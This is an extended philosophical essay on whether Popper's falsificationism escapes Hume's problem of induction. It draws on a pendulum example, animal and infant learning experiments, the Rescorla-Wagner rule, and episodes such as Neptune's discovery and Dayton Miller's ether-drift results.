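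He therefore advises scientists to propose bold theories, meaning theories that say a great deal, and to test them severely. A bold theory is more interesting than a cautious one even before anyone has tested it. It may well fail, but the test that refutes it can reveal facts and problems that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Popper has given up on justifying theories from observations, so he has no reason to follow the usual advice to go no further than the evidence. He even denies that science aims at probable theories, because the more a theory says, the less probable it is.

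### A pendulum

Suppose three people disagree about what determines the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing across and back. One thinks the period is proportional to the mass of the bob, another to the length of the string, and the third to the square root of the length. They first measure a period of about 2 seconds for a 1 kg bob on a 1 m string. This doesn't test any of the laws, since they use it to set the constant in each. With *T* for period in seconds, *m* for mass in kilograms and *L* for length in metres, the laws become *T* = 2*m*, *T* = 2*L* and *T* = 2√*L*. Then they try a heavier bob, and after that a longer string.

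| String | Bob | *T* = 2*m* | *T* = 2*L* | *T* = 2√*L* | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 kg | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | about 2 s |
| 1 m | 2 kg | 4 s | 2 s | 2 s | about 2 s |
| 4 m | 1 kg | 2 s | 8 s | 4 s | about 4 s |

The result with the heavier bob refutes the mass law, which implies that the period should have doubled. The result with the longer string refutes the length law by *modus tollens*. If the period is 2*L* and the string is 4 m long, the period is 8 seconds. The string is 4 m long and the period is not 8 seconds, so the period is not 2*L*. Only the square-root law remains unrefuted.

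It is tempting to say that the measurements have established this law. They would have done so if the three people had known that one of their laws was true, since deduction would then have left only the last. But they had no way of observing that. They had simply thought of three laws, and many others fit the same readings. One of them is

*T* = (2*L* + 4)/3,

which also gives 2 seconds at 1 m and 4 seconds at 4 m. Another is

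*T* = 2√*L* + *c*(*L* − 1)(*L* − 4),

where *c* can be any number. At both of the lengths they tried, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term disappears whatever *c* is. Each value of *c* gives a different law, so infinitely many laws agree with every measurement and disagree about other lengths.

Popper knew this. In his Cambridge lecture he says that the observations which raise a problem leave "an immense number of possible theories, good and bad", and that all we can do is jump to one of them and test it. We could next test a pendulum 9 m long, for which the square-root law implies a period of 6 seconds and the straight-line law (2*L* + 4)/3 implies about 7.3. A real pendulum of that length takes about 6 seconds, which rules out the straight-line law, and also the laws with the extra term unless *c* is close to zero. But anyone can multiply the extra term by (*L* − 9) to get infinitely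 many new laws that fit this reading too, and can do the same after every further test.

Popper has a reason to try the square-root law before the straight-line one. If the constants aren't fixed in advance, readings at two lengths can refute *T* = *k*√*L*, but it takes three to refute *T* = *aL* + *b*, because some straight line passes through any two points. He counts a law that fewer readings can refute as simpler and bolder, but he doesn't offer this as a sign that the law is true.

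Suppose a rival law gives a pendulum's period as 2√*L* until the end of this year and 2*L* from then on. It fits every reading so far, and nobody can refute it before the year ends. Popper can decline to adopt it because it solves no problem that the plain square-root law leaves unsolved, but he can't say that the readings so far make it any less likely to be true. Hume's problem about the future therefore returns as a choice between two unrefuted theories, which is pressing for anyone who has to act on one of them.

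The plain square-root law is false for wide swings. If the pendulum swings out to 90 degrees on each side, its period is about 18 per cent longer than the law implies. The law remains an excellent approximation for small swings. Popper took the same view of Newton's physics. No theory had been more successful, yet physicists came to regard it as only a very good approximation, and Popper thought this was the best proof that success doesn't establish a theory.

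### What he kept of Hume

Popper thought that the problem of induction arose from an apparent clash between three claims: nobody can justify a law by observation, because a law covers more cases than anyone can observe; science uses laws all the time; and only observation and experiment may decide whether science accepts or rejects a law. The physicist Max Born, whose statement of the problem Popper borrowed, gave up the last claim and put his trust in induction as a "metaphysical principle", which he called a question of faith. Popper kept all three and said they were consistent as long as scientists accept laws only tentatively and use observation to reject them.

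Popper keeps all of Hume's logical argument, including its application to probability. If anything, he states the conclusion more strongly. He writes that no number of observed instances can have "the slightest bearing" on unobserved ones, while Hume allowed that we may justly infer the unobserved from the observed.

Popper gives up the demand that we justify our beliefs. He thinks Hume assumed that lacking sufficient reasons for a belief is itself a sufficient reason to abandon it, and therefore could see custom only as irrational. It is doubtful that Hume assumed this, but many readers of his argument do. Popper agrees with Hume that belief has no rational basis if it means being unable to doubt the laws of nature. But he sees nothing irrational in accepting a theory for the time being while looking for a test that it might fail.

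Popper gave up the search for justification but kept the search for truth. He opened the first chapter of *Realism and the Aim of Science*, a sequel to his first book, with lines by the Greek poet Xenophanes, who says that even a man who happened to utter the perfect truth would not know it, since all is "a woven web of guesses". Likewise, a scientist can aim at a true theory, and may even have one, without knowing that it is true.

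Someone who wants a reason to expect a loaf of bread to nourish him may feel that Popper changes the subject by offering a theory about bread that nobody has yet refuted. Popper acknowledges that such a theory doesn't provide that reason. He says that there can be no good reasons for expecting even the best-tested theory to succeed in practice, and that this is precisely what Hume showed.

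## Do we learn by repetition or by guessing?

Popper accepted Hume's argument that nobody can justify induction, but he rejected Hume's explanation of why we expect the future to resemble the past. Hume thought that repeated experience produces our expectations, whereas Popper thought that people and animals guess at a regularity first, often after a single event, and give up the guess when it fails. Popper denied that anyone makes inductions, and in *The Problem of Induction* he calls the belief that we do "a kind of optical illusion".

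Popper set out his case against Hume's psychology in the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, which reprints his Cambridge lecture. He argued partly from examples and partly from logic.

### Puppies, pianos and clocks

Popper takes his best example from a report by F. Bäge, who held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some young puppies. They sniffed at it once and ran, and nothing would bring them back to sniff again. A few days later they sneezed and ran away at the sight of a cigarette or even a rolled-up piece of white paper.

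Hume thought adults can learn from one case, like the woman who won't eat a second berry, because long experience has already taught them that like objects have like effects. Popper thinks Hume was explaining away an awkward fact, and that the explanation fails for puppies. Very young animals haven't had time for a vast number of repetitions, and a good deal of what they meet must be new to them.

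This counts against Hume's claim that a first instance has little or no force until a general habit has formed. But it isn't decisive, because even a young puppy has had some weeks of smelling things and finding out what they are like. Bäge's report can't show whether the puppies were born able to learn from one sniff or quickly acquired that ability.

Popper's other examples are weaker. Someone who practises a difficult passage on the piano ends up playing it without attention, and a cyclist who began with a rule about steering into a fall forgets the rule. Popper infers that repetition tends to remove conscious beliefs rather than create them. But Hume never thought custom needed conscious reflection. His traveller stops at the river's edge without recalling any drownings. Popper also points out that children are often more dogmatic than adults, although adults have had more repetitions.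 Hume can reply that adults have also met more exceptions, which on his theory weaken belief.

Popper accepts that repetition sometimes produces an expectation, but he regards such cases as exceptional. For example, we may not notice a clock ticking until it stops, and our surprise shows that we expected the next tick.

### Similar in what respect?

Popper's logical argument starts from the fact that no two events are exactly alike. One event can repeat another only in some respect, and it can affect a creature as a repetition only if the creature responds to the two as alike. The puppies treated the roll of paper as another cigarette, but a spider might not have.

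Suppose a man eats a round brown loaf and it nourishes him, and he then finds a long white loaf and a round brown stone. If he sorts things by shape and colour, the stone is another case of what he ate, but if he sorts them by smell, the white loaf is. What he expects to nourish him therefore depends on how he sorts things as well as on his experience of the first loaf.

Popper concludes that a creature needs a point of view, made up of needs, interests and expectations, before anything can count as a repetition for it. If that point of view came from earlier repetitions, the creature would have needed a point of view for those to count as repetitions too, and so on. Popper thinks this infinite regress is exactly like the one Hume used against attempts to justify induction by experience.

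Popper once told some physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. His point was that scientific observation is selective and needs a problem or interest to guide it.

Popper then considers the objection that someone might build a machine that receives a series of coloured counters and, after enough repetitions, works out the law of their succession. He has no doubt that this could be done. But he says the builders would have to solve the problem of similarity for the machine by deciding beforehand which counters to treat as the same and what kinds of law it can find.

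That is true, and it refutes the view that a mind with no built-in tendencies could learn from repetition. It doesn't show that repetition contributes nothing to learning. Once the builders have chosen the categories, the machine learns which colour follows which from the counters it has received, and it would have learned a different law from a different series. If that is induction, Popper has granted that induction is possible for anything with suitable categories.

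Hume's theory can accommodate those categories. He writes in the *Enquiry* that we expect similar effects from causes which "appear similar", so he already meant similarity as it strikes us. He lists resemblance as one of the natural principles that lead the mind from one idea to another, and he doesn't try to derive it from repetition. He also says that animals owe much of their knowledge directly to nature. So Hume can stop the regress at an inborn tendency to find some things alike, which is much the same place Popper stops it.

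Popper would answer that this still puts expectation before repetition, which reverses Hume's order. I think this uses "expectation" too broadly. An infant who responds alike to two flames need not expect anything of either. Her sense of similarity leads her to treat them as the same sort of thing, but she still has to learn that flames are hot. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that nobody could acquire a habit without an inborn standard of similarity, because without one everything would be equally like everything else. He saw no conflict between this and learning by induction.

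### What we are born expecting

Popper's own theory needs inborn expectations as well as a sense of similarity. He compares asking whether hypothesis or observation comes first to asking whether the hen or the egg does, and answers that before any hypothesis there was an earlier kind of hypothesis. If we go back far enough, we reach the expectations we are born with. A newborn baby "expects" to be fed, in the sense that its responses suit a world in which someone feeds it. This expectation may be wrong, since the baby's parents may abandon it.

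According to Popper, one of the most important of these inborn expectations is that there are regularities to find. Kant held that the mind imposes laws on nature and must succeed in doing so. Popper agrees that we try to impose them, but he thinks we can fail. The expectation of regularity comes before all experience but can still be false, since he says we could easily construct surroundings so chaotic that we would find no regularity in them and die.

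In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper uses the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's work on imprinting to illustrate learning without repetition. A newly hatched gosling adopts the first moving thing it sees as its mother. One sight is enough because it triggers expectations that are mostly inborn. The gosling never revises its choice, but people generally can. Popper thinks we learn in two phases, a dogmatic one in which we jump to a conclusion and a critical one in which disappointment makes us give it up. For example, a child who has learned to say "mice" may say "hice" for "houses" and then correct it.

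The child's mistake doesn't favour Popper as clearly as he supposes. It is a guess that goes beyond what the child has heard, but the child made it by extending a pattern from familiar words to a new one, which is how a Humean would describe it too.

Popper calls imprinting "noninductive" because it involves no repetition, but then says this is "purely terminological" and that he would change his terms if someone insisted on calling it inductive. This is a large concession, because Hume's argument applies to any step from what we have observed to what we haven't, whether after one case or a thousand. A gosling that sees a thing once and follows it the next day has taken that step. Popper can still say that the sight triggered the gosling's expectation without supporting it, but Hume also says that custom produces expectations without supporting them.

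### Does psychology follow logic?

Popper has a general reason for thinking that nobody learns by induction. He believes that Hume's two answers, that induction is invalid and that we can't help relying on it, together make all knowledge an irrational habit. He avoids this conclusion with what he calls the principle of transference, by which the solution to the logical problem of induction "can, with some care, be directly transferred" to the psychological and pragmatic problems. Since he holds that observations can refute theories but can't establish them, he concludes that people, too, learn by guessing and finding out that they were wrong.

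In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper says more bluntly that "what is true in logic is true in psychology", though he admits that this is a rather daring conjecture. Burgoyne (2018) quotes the claim and objects that the appeal to logic ruins it.

Taken literally, the principle is false. People who know that rain makes the street wet sometimes conclude from a wet street that it has rained. This inference is invalid, since a burst pipe would also wet the street. Schramm's *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* gives an even simpler case, though it is discussing a different part of Popper's work. A person can believe both a statement and its denial, even though they can't both be true. So the invalidity of an inference is no evidence that nobody draws it.

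The psychologist Arne Friemuth Petersen, who favours Popper's approach, makes this mistake when he says that most theories of learning are inductivist "and therefore logically invalid". A theory can accurately describe people making invalid inferences without itself being invalid.

A weaker version of the principle does hold. If trial and error is logically sound and needs no induction, then a creature could learn that way without breaking any rule of logic. Popper's psychology is therefore possible, but we need experiments to find out whether it is true of puppies or people. Popper himself had insisted in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* on separating the psychology of knowledge from its logic.

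The similarity argument doesn't depend on transference, since it shows only that learning from repetition requires something else. This is a legitimate use of logic in psychology.

### Rats and infants

Some of the best evidence for inborn expectations came after Popper's lecture. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave thirsty rats water with a distinctive taste and rigged the spout so that each lick also set off a flash and a click. They made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others an electric shock. They then tested the taste separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste but drank the bright, noisy water. The shocked rats did the opposite.

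Both groups had met the taste and the flash together, so mere conjunction can't explain the difference. In 1982 Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan found the same kind of selectivity in day-old rats, which learned to avoid a taste after illness and a texture after shock. A follower of Hume might suggest that the older rats had learned from a lifetime of eating that illness comes from food, but day-old rats have had hardly any time to learn this. So Popper was right that some creatures are born biased towards certain conclusions. They still need experience, though, because a rat that has never been ill after a taste doesn't avoid it.

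Hume said that, as far as reason alone can show, anything may produce anything. The rats' bias is consistent with this because it is an instinct, not a discovery of reason. But it shows that custom connects some things far more readily than others, which Hume's account leaves out.

A second experiment tested what repetition does when an animal already knows what to expect. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then measured how much a signal reduced their pressing. He played some of them a noise followed by a shock sixteen times, then gave them the noise and a light together, followed by a shock, eight times. Other rats had only the eight trials with both signals. Kamin then turned on the light alone and scored the rats from 0, if they stopped pressing altogether, to 0.5, if the light made no difference. The rats first trained on the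 noise alone scored about 0.45, and the others about 0.05.

Both groups had seen the light eight times, each time followed by a shock. On a simple theory of custom, they should have feared the light equally. Kamin proposed that a rat learns from a shock only if the shock surprises it, and that the first group already expected the shock because of the noise. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it became a standard test for theories of learning.

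Blocking is less dependable than the textbooks suggest. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Elisa Maes and colleagues (2016) reported fifteen experiments that failed to find it using procedures very similar or identical to published ones. They suspected that journals had published the successes and not the failures. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that current theories predict no blocking under some of the conditions they used. So blocking probably does occur, but it is not enough on its own to support a theory of learning.

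The clearest evidence on Hume's side comes from infants. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played babies two minutes of synthetic speech, made by repeating four three-syllable nonsense words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next one, so the transition probability was 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so it was 1/3. These probabilities were the only cue to where words began and ended.

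The babies then heard some of the words and some "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. They listened to the part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to the words for 6.77. Infants tend to listen longer to what is less familiar. The part-words had also occurred less often, so the babies might only have counted how often they heard each one. In 1998 the same three researchers made the words and part-words equally frequent, and the babies still told them apart.

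These babies learned something like Hume's proportions from two minutes of repetition, without being rewarded or set a problem. Popper could say that they came equipped to hear one "bi" as the same syllable as another, and to attend to what follows what. He could also say that they were guessing the next syllable and being corrected, which the experiment doesn't rule out. But he can't easily say that repetition only tested their guesses, because they had no reason to guess that "da" would follow "bi" until they had heard it do so.

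### A rule with both in it

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that makes the dispute more exact. It says that after each trial a creature changes its expectation by a fixed fraction of its error. If *V* is how strongly it expects the outcome, and 1 is the most it can expect, then after each trial in which the outcome occurs

new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (1 − *V*),

where 0.3 is the learning rate, chosen here for illustration. Take Hume's newcomer, who has never met a flame and so begins with no expectation of heat.

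| Pairing of flame and heat | Expectation before | Error | Change | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

After *n* pairings the expectation is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.97 after ten. It grows gradually, as Hume said belief does. If the fourth flame gives no heat, the error is 0 − 0.657, and the expectation falls by 0.3 × 0.657 to about 0.46.

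The rule also reproduces an effect that Hume noticed, which is that a recent shipwreck affects an observer more than an old one. Suppose nineteen ships in twenty return to port, and an observer's expectation of a safe return has settled at about 0.95. One wreck reduces it to 0.665, because the latest voyage always has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147.

When an animal meets two signals together, Rescorla and Wagner calculate the error from the signals' combined expectation. This gives Kamin's result. With a learning rate of 0.3 for each signal, the expectation attached to the noise is about 0.997 after sixteen pairings with the shock. The shock then produces almost no error, so the light can never gain more than 0.002. In rats that begin with both signals, the light reaches almost 0.5.

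Garcia's rats are harder for Rescorla and Wagner's rule to explain. The rule gets the learning rate by multiplying a number for the signal by a number for the outcome. The rats that fell ill learned more about the taste than about the flash and click, so the taste must have the larger number. But the rats that were shocked learned more about the flash and click, so the taste must also have the smaller number, which is impossible. The rule can fit both results only with a separate rate for each combination of signal and outcome, and the results with newborn rats suggest that some of these rates are inborn. With a rate close to 1, a single experience would be enough for learning, as with the cigarette.

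The rule gets other things wrong too. For example, a rat that has often heard a noise with nothing following it is slow to learn that the noise now means a shock. According to the rule, the rat's expectation is still zero, so it should learn as fast as any other rat. Even so, the rule is a fair test of the two philosophers' views, since it combines what each thought essential.

Popper could welcome the role of error in this account of learning. A creature learns because what happens differs from what it expected, and a thousand repetitions that it fully expected would teach it nothing more. Hume instead treated each conjunction as adding to the habit, whatever else the creature expected.

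But the rule is not Popper's method either. It needs no initial guess, since the newcomer starts with an expectation of zero and learns from the first flame. It also eliminates nothing, because a failure only lowers an expectation. Most importantly, each success raises the expectation of another, which is the inductive step Popper said neither people nor animals take. da Silva (2019), in *A causalidade e a indução*, concludes that Popper reformed Hume's thought more than he demolished it. That seems right about the psychology of learning, which still works by custom, though custom is more selective than Hume realised and depends on surprise.

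### Learning and justification

None of this settles whether our expectations are justified. Popper rightly separates his answer to the logical problem from his psychology, and tells readers they may forget the psychology. Even if every experiment had supported his psychology, Hume's argument about the next loaf would be just as strong, because a guess about the unobserved needs justification as much as a habit does, if either needs it. The newcomer's 0.657 is calculated from three flames and a learning rate, and gives no reason to think that the fourth flame will be hot.

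Whether we make inductions matters to Popper's claim that logic and the mind never clash. He meant to save us from Hume's supposed irrationalism by showing that we don't make them. If rats, infants and adults do, he needs another reply. He could say that we should correct the habit where we can, as we correct other fallacies, or he could accept that it is a good habit that nobody can support with an argument, which is close to what Hume thought.

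Correcting an expectation also requires more than refuting a law. One cold flame refutes "all flames are hot" by deduction alone. But deduction is not enough to justify expecting less heat from the next flame because the last one was cold, since that treats an observed failure as evidence about an unobserved case.

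## Can a theory be refuted without relying on induction?

We can deduce "not all swans are white" from "this swan is black", but someone first has to establish that the swan is black. Popper claimed that scientists can do without induction. He therefore had to explain how they can accept such a report, and know that the theory is at fault when a prediction fails, without using past experience as a guide to what they haven't observed.

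### Is it a swan?

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) calls the reports that can refute a theory basic statements. Each has the form "there is a so-and-so at such a place and time," as in "There is a black swan on this river this morning." The thing reported must also be observable, so that anybody in the right position could check it.

The form of a basic statement matters because a law alone doesn't imply any basic statement. "All swans are white" implies only that if there is a swan here, it is white. That is true of every place without a swan, so if such statements counted as tests, the law would pass almost everywhere, and so would "all swans are black". Popper points out that the two laws don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that there are no swans. But a report of a black swan does contradict "all swans are white".

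Popper thinks that seeing the swan does not fully explain why we accept the report. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because calling something glass or water implies that it would behave in certain ways in other circumstances. Similarly, the black bird on the river may turn out to be a painted goose. We could examine its feathers, but that would give us another report that someone could question, and the checking has no natural end.

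Popper takes the difficulty of justifying observation reports from the early nineteenth-century German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries. Either we accept some reports without argument, support each report by another forever, or say that perception justifies them. Fries chose perception. Popper says that scientists stop at reports that are easy to test and that they are likely to agree on, and accept these by decision. If anyone objects, the testing can start again, but the objector has to offer a contrary report and explain how others can check it, not merely express doubt.

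On this view, what scientists see may cause them to accept a report, but it no more justifies the report than thumping the table would. Popper compares the decision to accept a report with a jury's verdict. The jury follows rules designed to find the truth, and the judge applies the law to the facts the jury finds, but the verdict may be mistaken and a higher court may quash it.

According to Norton, Hans Reichenbach replied in 1935 that Popper had reintroduced induction. No observation is absolutely certain, so an observation report can be at most highly probable, and a refutation that depends on it can't be purely deductive.

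Reichenbach is right about the uncertainty, but the step from the observation to the refutation doesn't need induction. Suppose a birdwatcher is 95 per cent sure that she has seen a black swan. Since a black swan implies that the law "all swans are white" is false, she should be at least 95 per cent sure that the law is false. This step needs only the rule that a statement can't be less probable than another statement that implies it. Induction comes in earlier. She is presumably 95 per cent sure of what she saw because birds that looked like this have nearly always turned out to be swans.

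Popper never claimed that refutations were certain. He wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", and he would not have given the report a probability at all. David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper and defends his views, develops this reply in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007). He says that scientists rely on observation reports because they are easy to check and replace, not because they are firm. The report is a guess, like the theory. Deduction shows that we can't keep both, and we drop the theory if nobody can find anything wrong with the report.

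Miller also has a good answer to the worry that observations depend on the theories they are supposed to test. He argues that this circularity can undermine a confirmation without undermining a refutation. Suppose a physicist tests a law about how metals expand when heated, using a mercury thermometer, whose scale assumes a law of the same kind. If her readings agree with the law, she has learned nothing, because she took it for granted. If they disagree, something must be wrong, because assuming the law led to a contradiction.

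Still, avoiding induction leaves Miller with a problem. If the law and the report are both unsupported guesses, we have a reason to think that one of them is false, but no reason to think that it is the law. Being easy to test doesn't make a report likely to be true. Agreement among observers would be evidence for the report if observers who agree are usually right, but we know that only from past experience. Hume has less trouble here, since he trusts the senses and memory about what is in front of us and raises his problem only about what lies beyond them. Popper holds that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond experience, so he extends Hume's problem to the reports he needs for refuting theories.

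### Which assumption is wrong?

Even if scientists agree on an observation report, they may still disagree about what it refutes. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own, because they need other assumptions to deduce a prediction from it.

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated for it. They had used Newton's laws, but they had also assumed that they knew of every body large enough to disturb the planet. Calling Newton's laws *N* and this assumption *K*, the refutation goes:

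- If *N* and *K*, then Uranus is here.
- Uranus is not here.
- So *N* and *K* are not both true.

Popper agrees that logic alone can't show which premise is false, because *modus tollens* refutes only the set of premises as a whole.

The astronomers blamed *K*. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, looked where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune within a degree of the spot.

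Mercury presented a similar problem. The point at which it comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained, a discrepancy that would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Astronomers trusted their measurements enough to worry about it. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, lay inside Mercury's orbit. The supposed planet came to be called Vulcan. A country doctor said he had seen it cross the sun, and two American astronomers reported it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In November 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravitation accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

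Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an anomalous orbit, and was right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan. When he proposed Vulcan, he had no way of deducing whether it existed. If anything, his success with Neptune encouraged the mistake.

The search for Vulcan could not have refuted Newton's theory. When a planet with a stated mass and orbit fails to appear, astronomers can conclude that there is no such planet. But, as Norton observes, this doesn't refute the vaguer claim that Newton's theory can account for Mercury's motion in some way. That claim doesn't imply any particular observation, so no observation can refute it.

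### Popper's rules against rescue

Popper's rule against explaining away failed predictions is meant to deal with this. Scientists may add an assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable than before, and they must then run new tests on the revised system. They may not dismiss an experiment without doing a counter-experiment, or put off the difficulty by saying that someone will eventually deduce the right result from the theory.

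Neptune satisfies the rule because the astronomers could work out where to look for it. So does Vulcan, since the rule is meant to stop people protecting a theory with assumptions that nobody can check, not to pick out true assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts Neptune's discovery with Popper's example of Marxism. In Popper's view, Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most developed economies, and when it came elsewhere, they made excuses that yielded no new predictions. Popper calls such additions ad hoc.

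It can be hard to tell whether an assumption is ad hoc. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies contract slightly in the direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper used this as his example of an ad hoc assumption because he thought it had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did. Popper admitted the mistake and then claimed only that the contraction hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory. He had misjudged his own example for twenty-five years, so physicists in the middle of a dispute can hardly expect the rule to settle it.

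Norton objects that someone who suggests the earth happens to be at rest in the ether is making an ad hoc suggestion if he knows that the experiments found no motion, but not if he has never heard of them. Norton thinks the evidence bears on the suggestion in the same way in both cases. This is a fair objection to any definition of "ad hoc" that depends on what the proposer knew. But Popper's rule about testability doesn't depend on that, because a hypothesis has the same consequences whoever thinks of it.

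Even a scientist who follows the rules has to decide which assumption to blame. Popper says this is often a guess made by "scientific instinct". Miller advises using auxiliary assumptions that are unadventurous and, for the time being, uncontroversial, so that suspicion falls on the bold theory under test. That is sensible, but it doesn't show which assumption is false. Popper notes that great advances often come from changing an assumption that everybody regarded as harmless, as when Einstein denied that two events that are simultaneous for one observer must be simultaneous for all.

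A further observation sometimes settles the matter. *K* implies that there is no other large body out there, and Galle's sighting of Neptune contradicted this. Given Galle's report, astronomers could reject *K* by deduction and no longer had to reject *N* because of Uranus's orbit. But before 1846, any reason to suspect *K* rather than *N* presumably came from Newton's long record of success. Popper can allow astronomers to gamble on *N*, but he can't count that record as a reason to expect the gamble to succeed.

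### Einstein's arithmetic

Norton's doubt that Einstein shared Popper's views rests partly on two episodes, one about Mercury and one about the ether.

In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a first version of general relativity. That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the theory implied 18 arcseconds per century for Mercury instead of 43. There is no record that this troubled Einstein. He kept the theory for another two years and gave it up only when its other defects had become undeniable. Norton thinks that new theories need this kind of stubbornness, because if their inventors don't persevere, nobody else will.

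One could reply that Einstein did not have to treat the calculation as a refutation. Newton's theory, with the known planets, gave none of the 43 arcseconds, so the new theory did better. He could also have attributed the missing 25 to unseen matter near the sun, since the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had already used such matter to explain the whole 43. But Popper's rule would have required him to propose an explanation of this kind and test it, and Norton's account gives no sign that he did.

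The calculation was a good guide in one respect, because the 1913 theory was false. But if Einstein had dropped the whole approach in June 1913, he might never have found the theory that replaced it. This suggests that we should distinguish giving up believing a theory from giving up working on it. Popper can require the first without requiring the second, though his talk of scientists "rejecting" theories makes it easy to confuse the two.

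### Does it have to happen twice?

A single black swan logically refutes "all swans are white", but Popper says scientists should not treat a theory as refuted because of a few stray reports. They should do so only after finding a reproducible effect that contradicts the theory. This requires them to propose a modest law, such as "the pointer jumps whenever the current is on", and test it successfully. Popper calls such a law a falsifying hypothesis.

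Colin McGinn objected in 2002 that refuting a theory still relies on induction. He argued that when an experiment goes against a theory, we have to be able to infer that future experiments will give the same result, which is an inductive inference. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, David Miller (2014) replies that critics of Popper repeatedly find places where scientists have to guess and then call the guesses conclusions of inductive inferences. A physicist who sees a pointer jump can guess that it will jump again and check whether it does, without claiming that the first jump was a reason to expect the second.

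Popper had given a similar answer to the biologist J. H. Woodger, who asked how many times an effect must occur before it counts as reproducible. Popper said that in some cases it need not recur at all, as long as people can test the report of it. If someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, other people can go and look, or question the keepers and read the records if the birds have died.

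This seems to me to answer McGinn's objection, which concerns what happens after a refutation. A universal law covers all times, so one failure makes it permanently false, and nobody has to predict another. But scientists also use repetition to decide whether the first report was true, and induction is harder to avoid there.

In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller (not David Miller) announced that he had detected motion through the ether, which contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists could not easily ignore him, since he was president of the American Physical Society and used parts of the apparatus from the 1887 experiment. Other experimenters then looked for the effect and didn't find it. Popper mentions this as a case in which physicists came to regard the later results as decisive and attributed Miller's to "unknown sources of error".

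The negative results of other ether-drift experiments refute the hypothesis that anyone who does the experiment properly will detect a drift. They don't contradict the report that Dayton Miller detected one on Mount Wilson. To conclude that he was mistaken, we have to apply the uniformity principle and suppose that if the ether had been drifting past his apparatus, it would also have drifted past the apparatus in the other experiments.

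Popper avoids the inference by adopting a rule that science ignores effects nobody can reproduce and leaves to metaphysics the question of whether unique, unrepeatable events ever happen. A rule isn't an inference, so Popper has not contradicted himself. But if an ether drift really did occur once, special relativity would be false, and physicists following the rule would go on accepting it. The rule therefore helps them find true theories only if real exceptions generally recur, and Popper can offer this only as another guess.

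Einstein's reaction shows how a working physicist handled the question. Popper praised him for saying at once that he would give up his theory if Dayton Miller's results were substantiated. Norton finds that Einstein did say something like this in a newspaper article of January 1926, but immediately added that there was practically no chance the results were right. After giving technical reasons, Einstein advised readers to bet against them and said he would gladly do so himself.

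Norton calls the concession rather empty, which seems a little harsh. A person can honestly say what would refute his theory while doubting that it will happen, and technical criticism of an experiment is what Popper recommends. The bet is more of a problem for Popper. Someone who offers a bet thinks one outcome is more likely than the other, and it is hard to believe that the theory's past success had nothing to do with Einstein's confidence. Einstein would have won the bet. In 1955 Robert Shankland and three colleagues reanalysed Dayton Miller's readings and attributed his result to chance variation and uneven temperatures around the apparatus.

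### What is left of the asymmetry

None of these difficulties affects the logical asymmetry between refuting a law and establishing one. But if observation can't give us a reason to believe anything about unobserved cases, it is much less clear that it can give us a reason to believe that a theory is false. For example, a measurement of 4 seconds refuted the law that a pendulum's period is proportional to its length, which implied a period of 8 seconds. That measurement gives us a reason to believe that the law is false only if we have a reason to believe that the clock was working. We didn't watch every part of the clock while the pendulum swung, and we trust it because clocks like it have been reliable. If Hume's argument means that past experience gives us no reason to trust the clock, then we have no reason to think that the measurement was right or that the law is false.

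David Miller seems willing to accept this, since he thinks nobody needs reasons of that kind. In *The Objectives of Science* he says that we test hypotheses because we think, "rightly or wrongly", that tests can sometimes show them to be false. He grants that observation can't establish its own reliability, but says it can reveal that some ways of observing lead to contradictory results. People discovered colour blindness in this way, and learned to run double-blind drug trials. This position is consistent, and someone who looks for contradictions among his guesses will find mistakes he would otherwise have missed. But if all his beliefs are equally unsupported, finding a contradiction doesn't give him a reason to give up one rather than another.

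Most of us would say that we do have a reason to trust the clock. It would have to be wrong by a factor of two to save the length law, and we have checked clocks too often to expect an error that large. So we can refute the law with a modest induction about clocks, whereas establishing the square-root law would take a much larger one, about every pendulum there will ever be. The asymmetry between refuting and establishing a law therefore survives as a difference in how much induction we need. But someone who accepts the smaller induction has to explain why past readings can support a belief about clocks but not one about pendulums.

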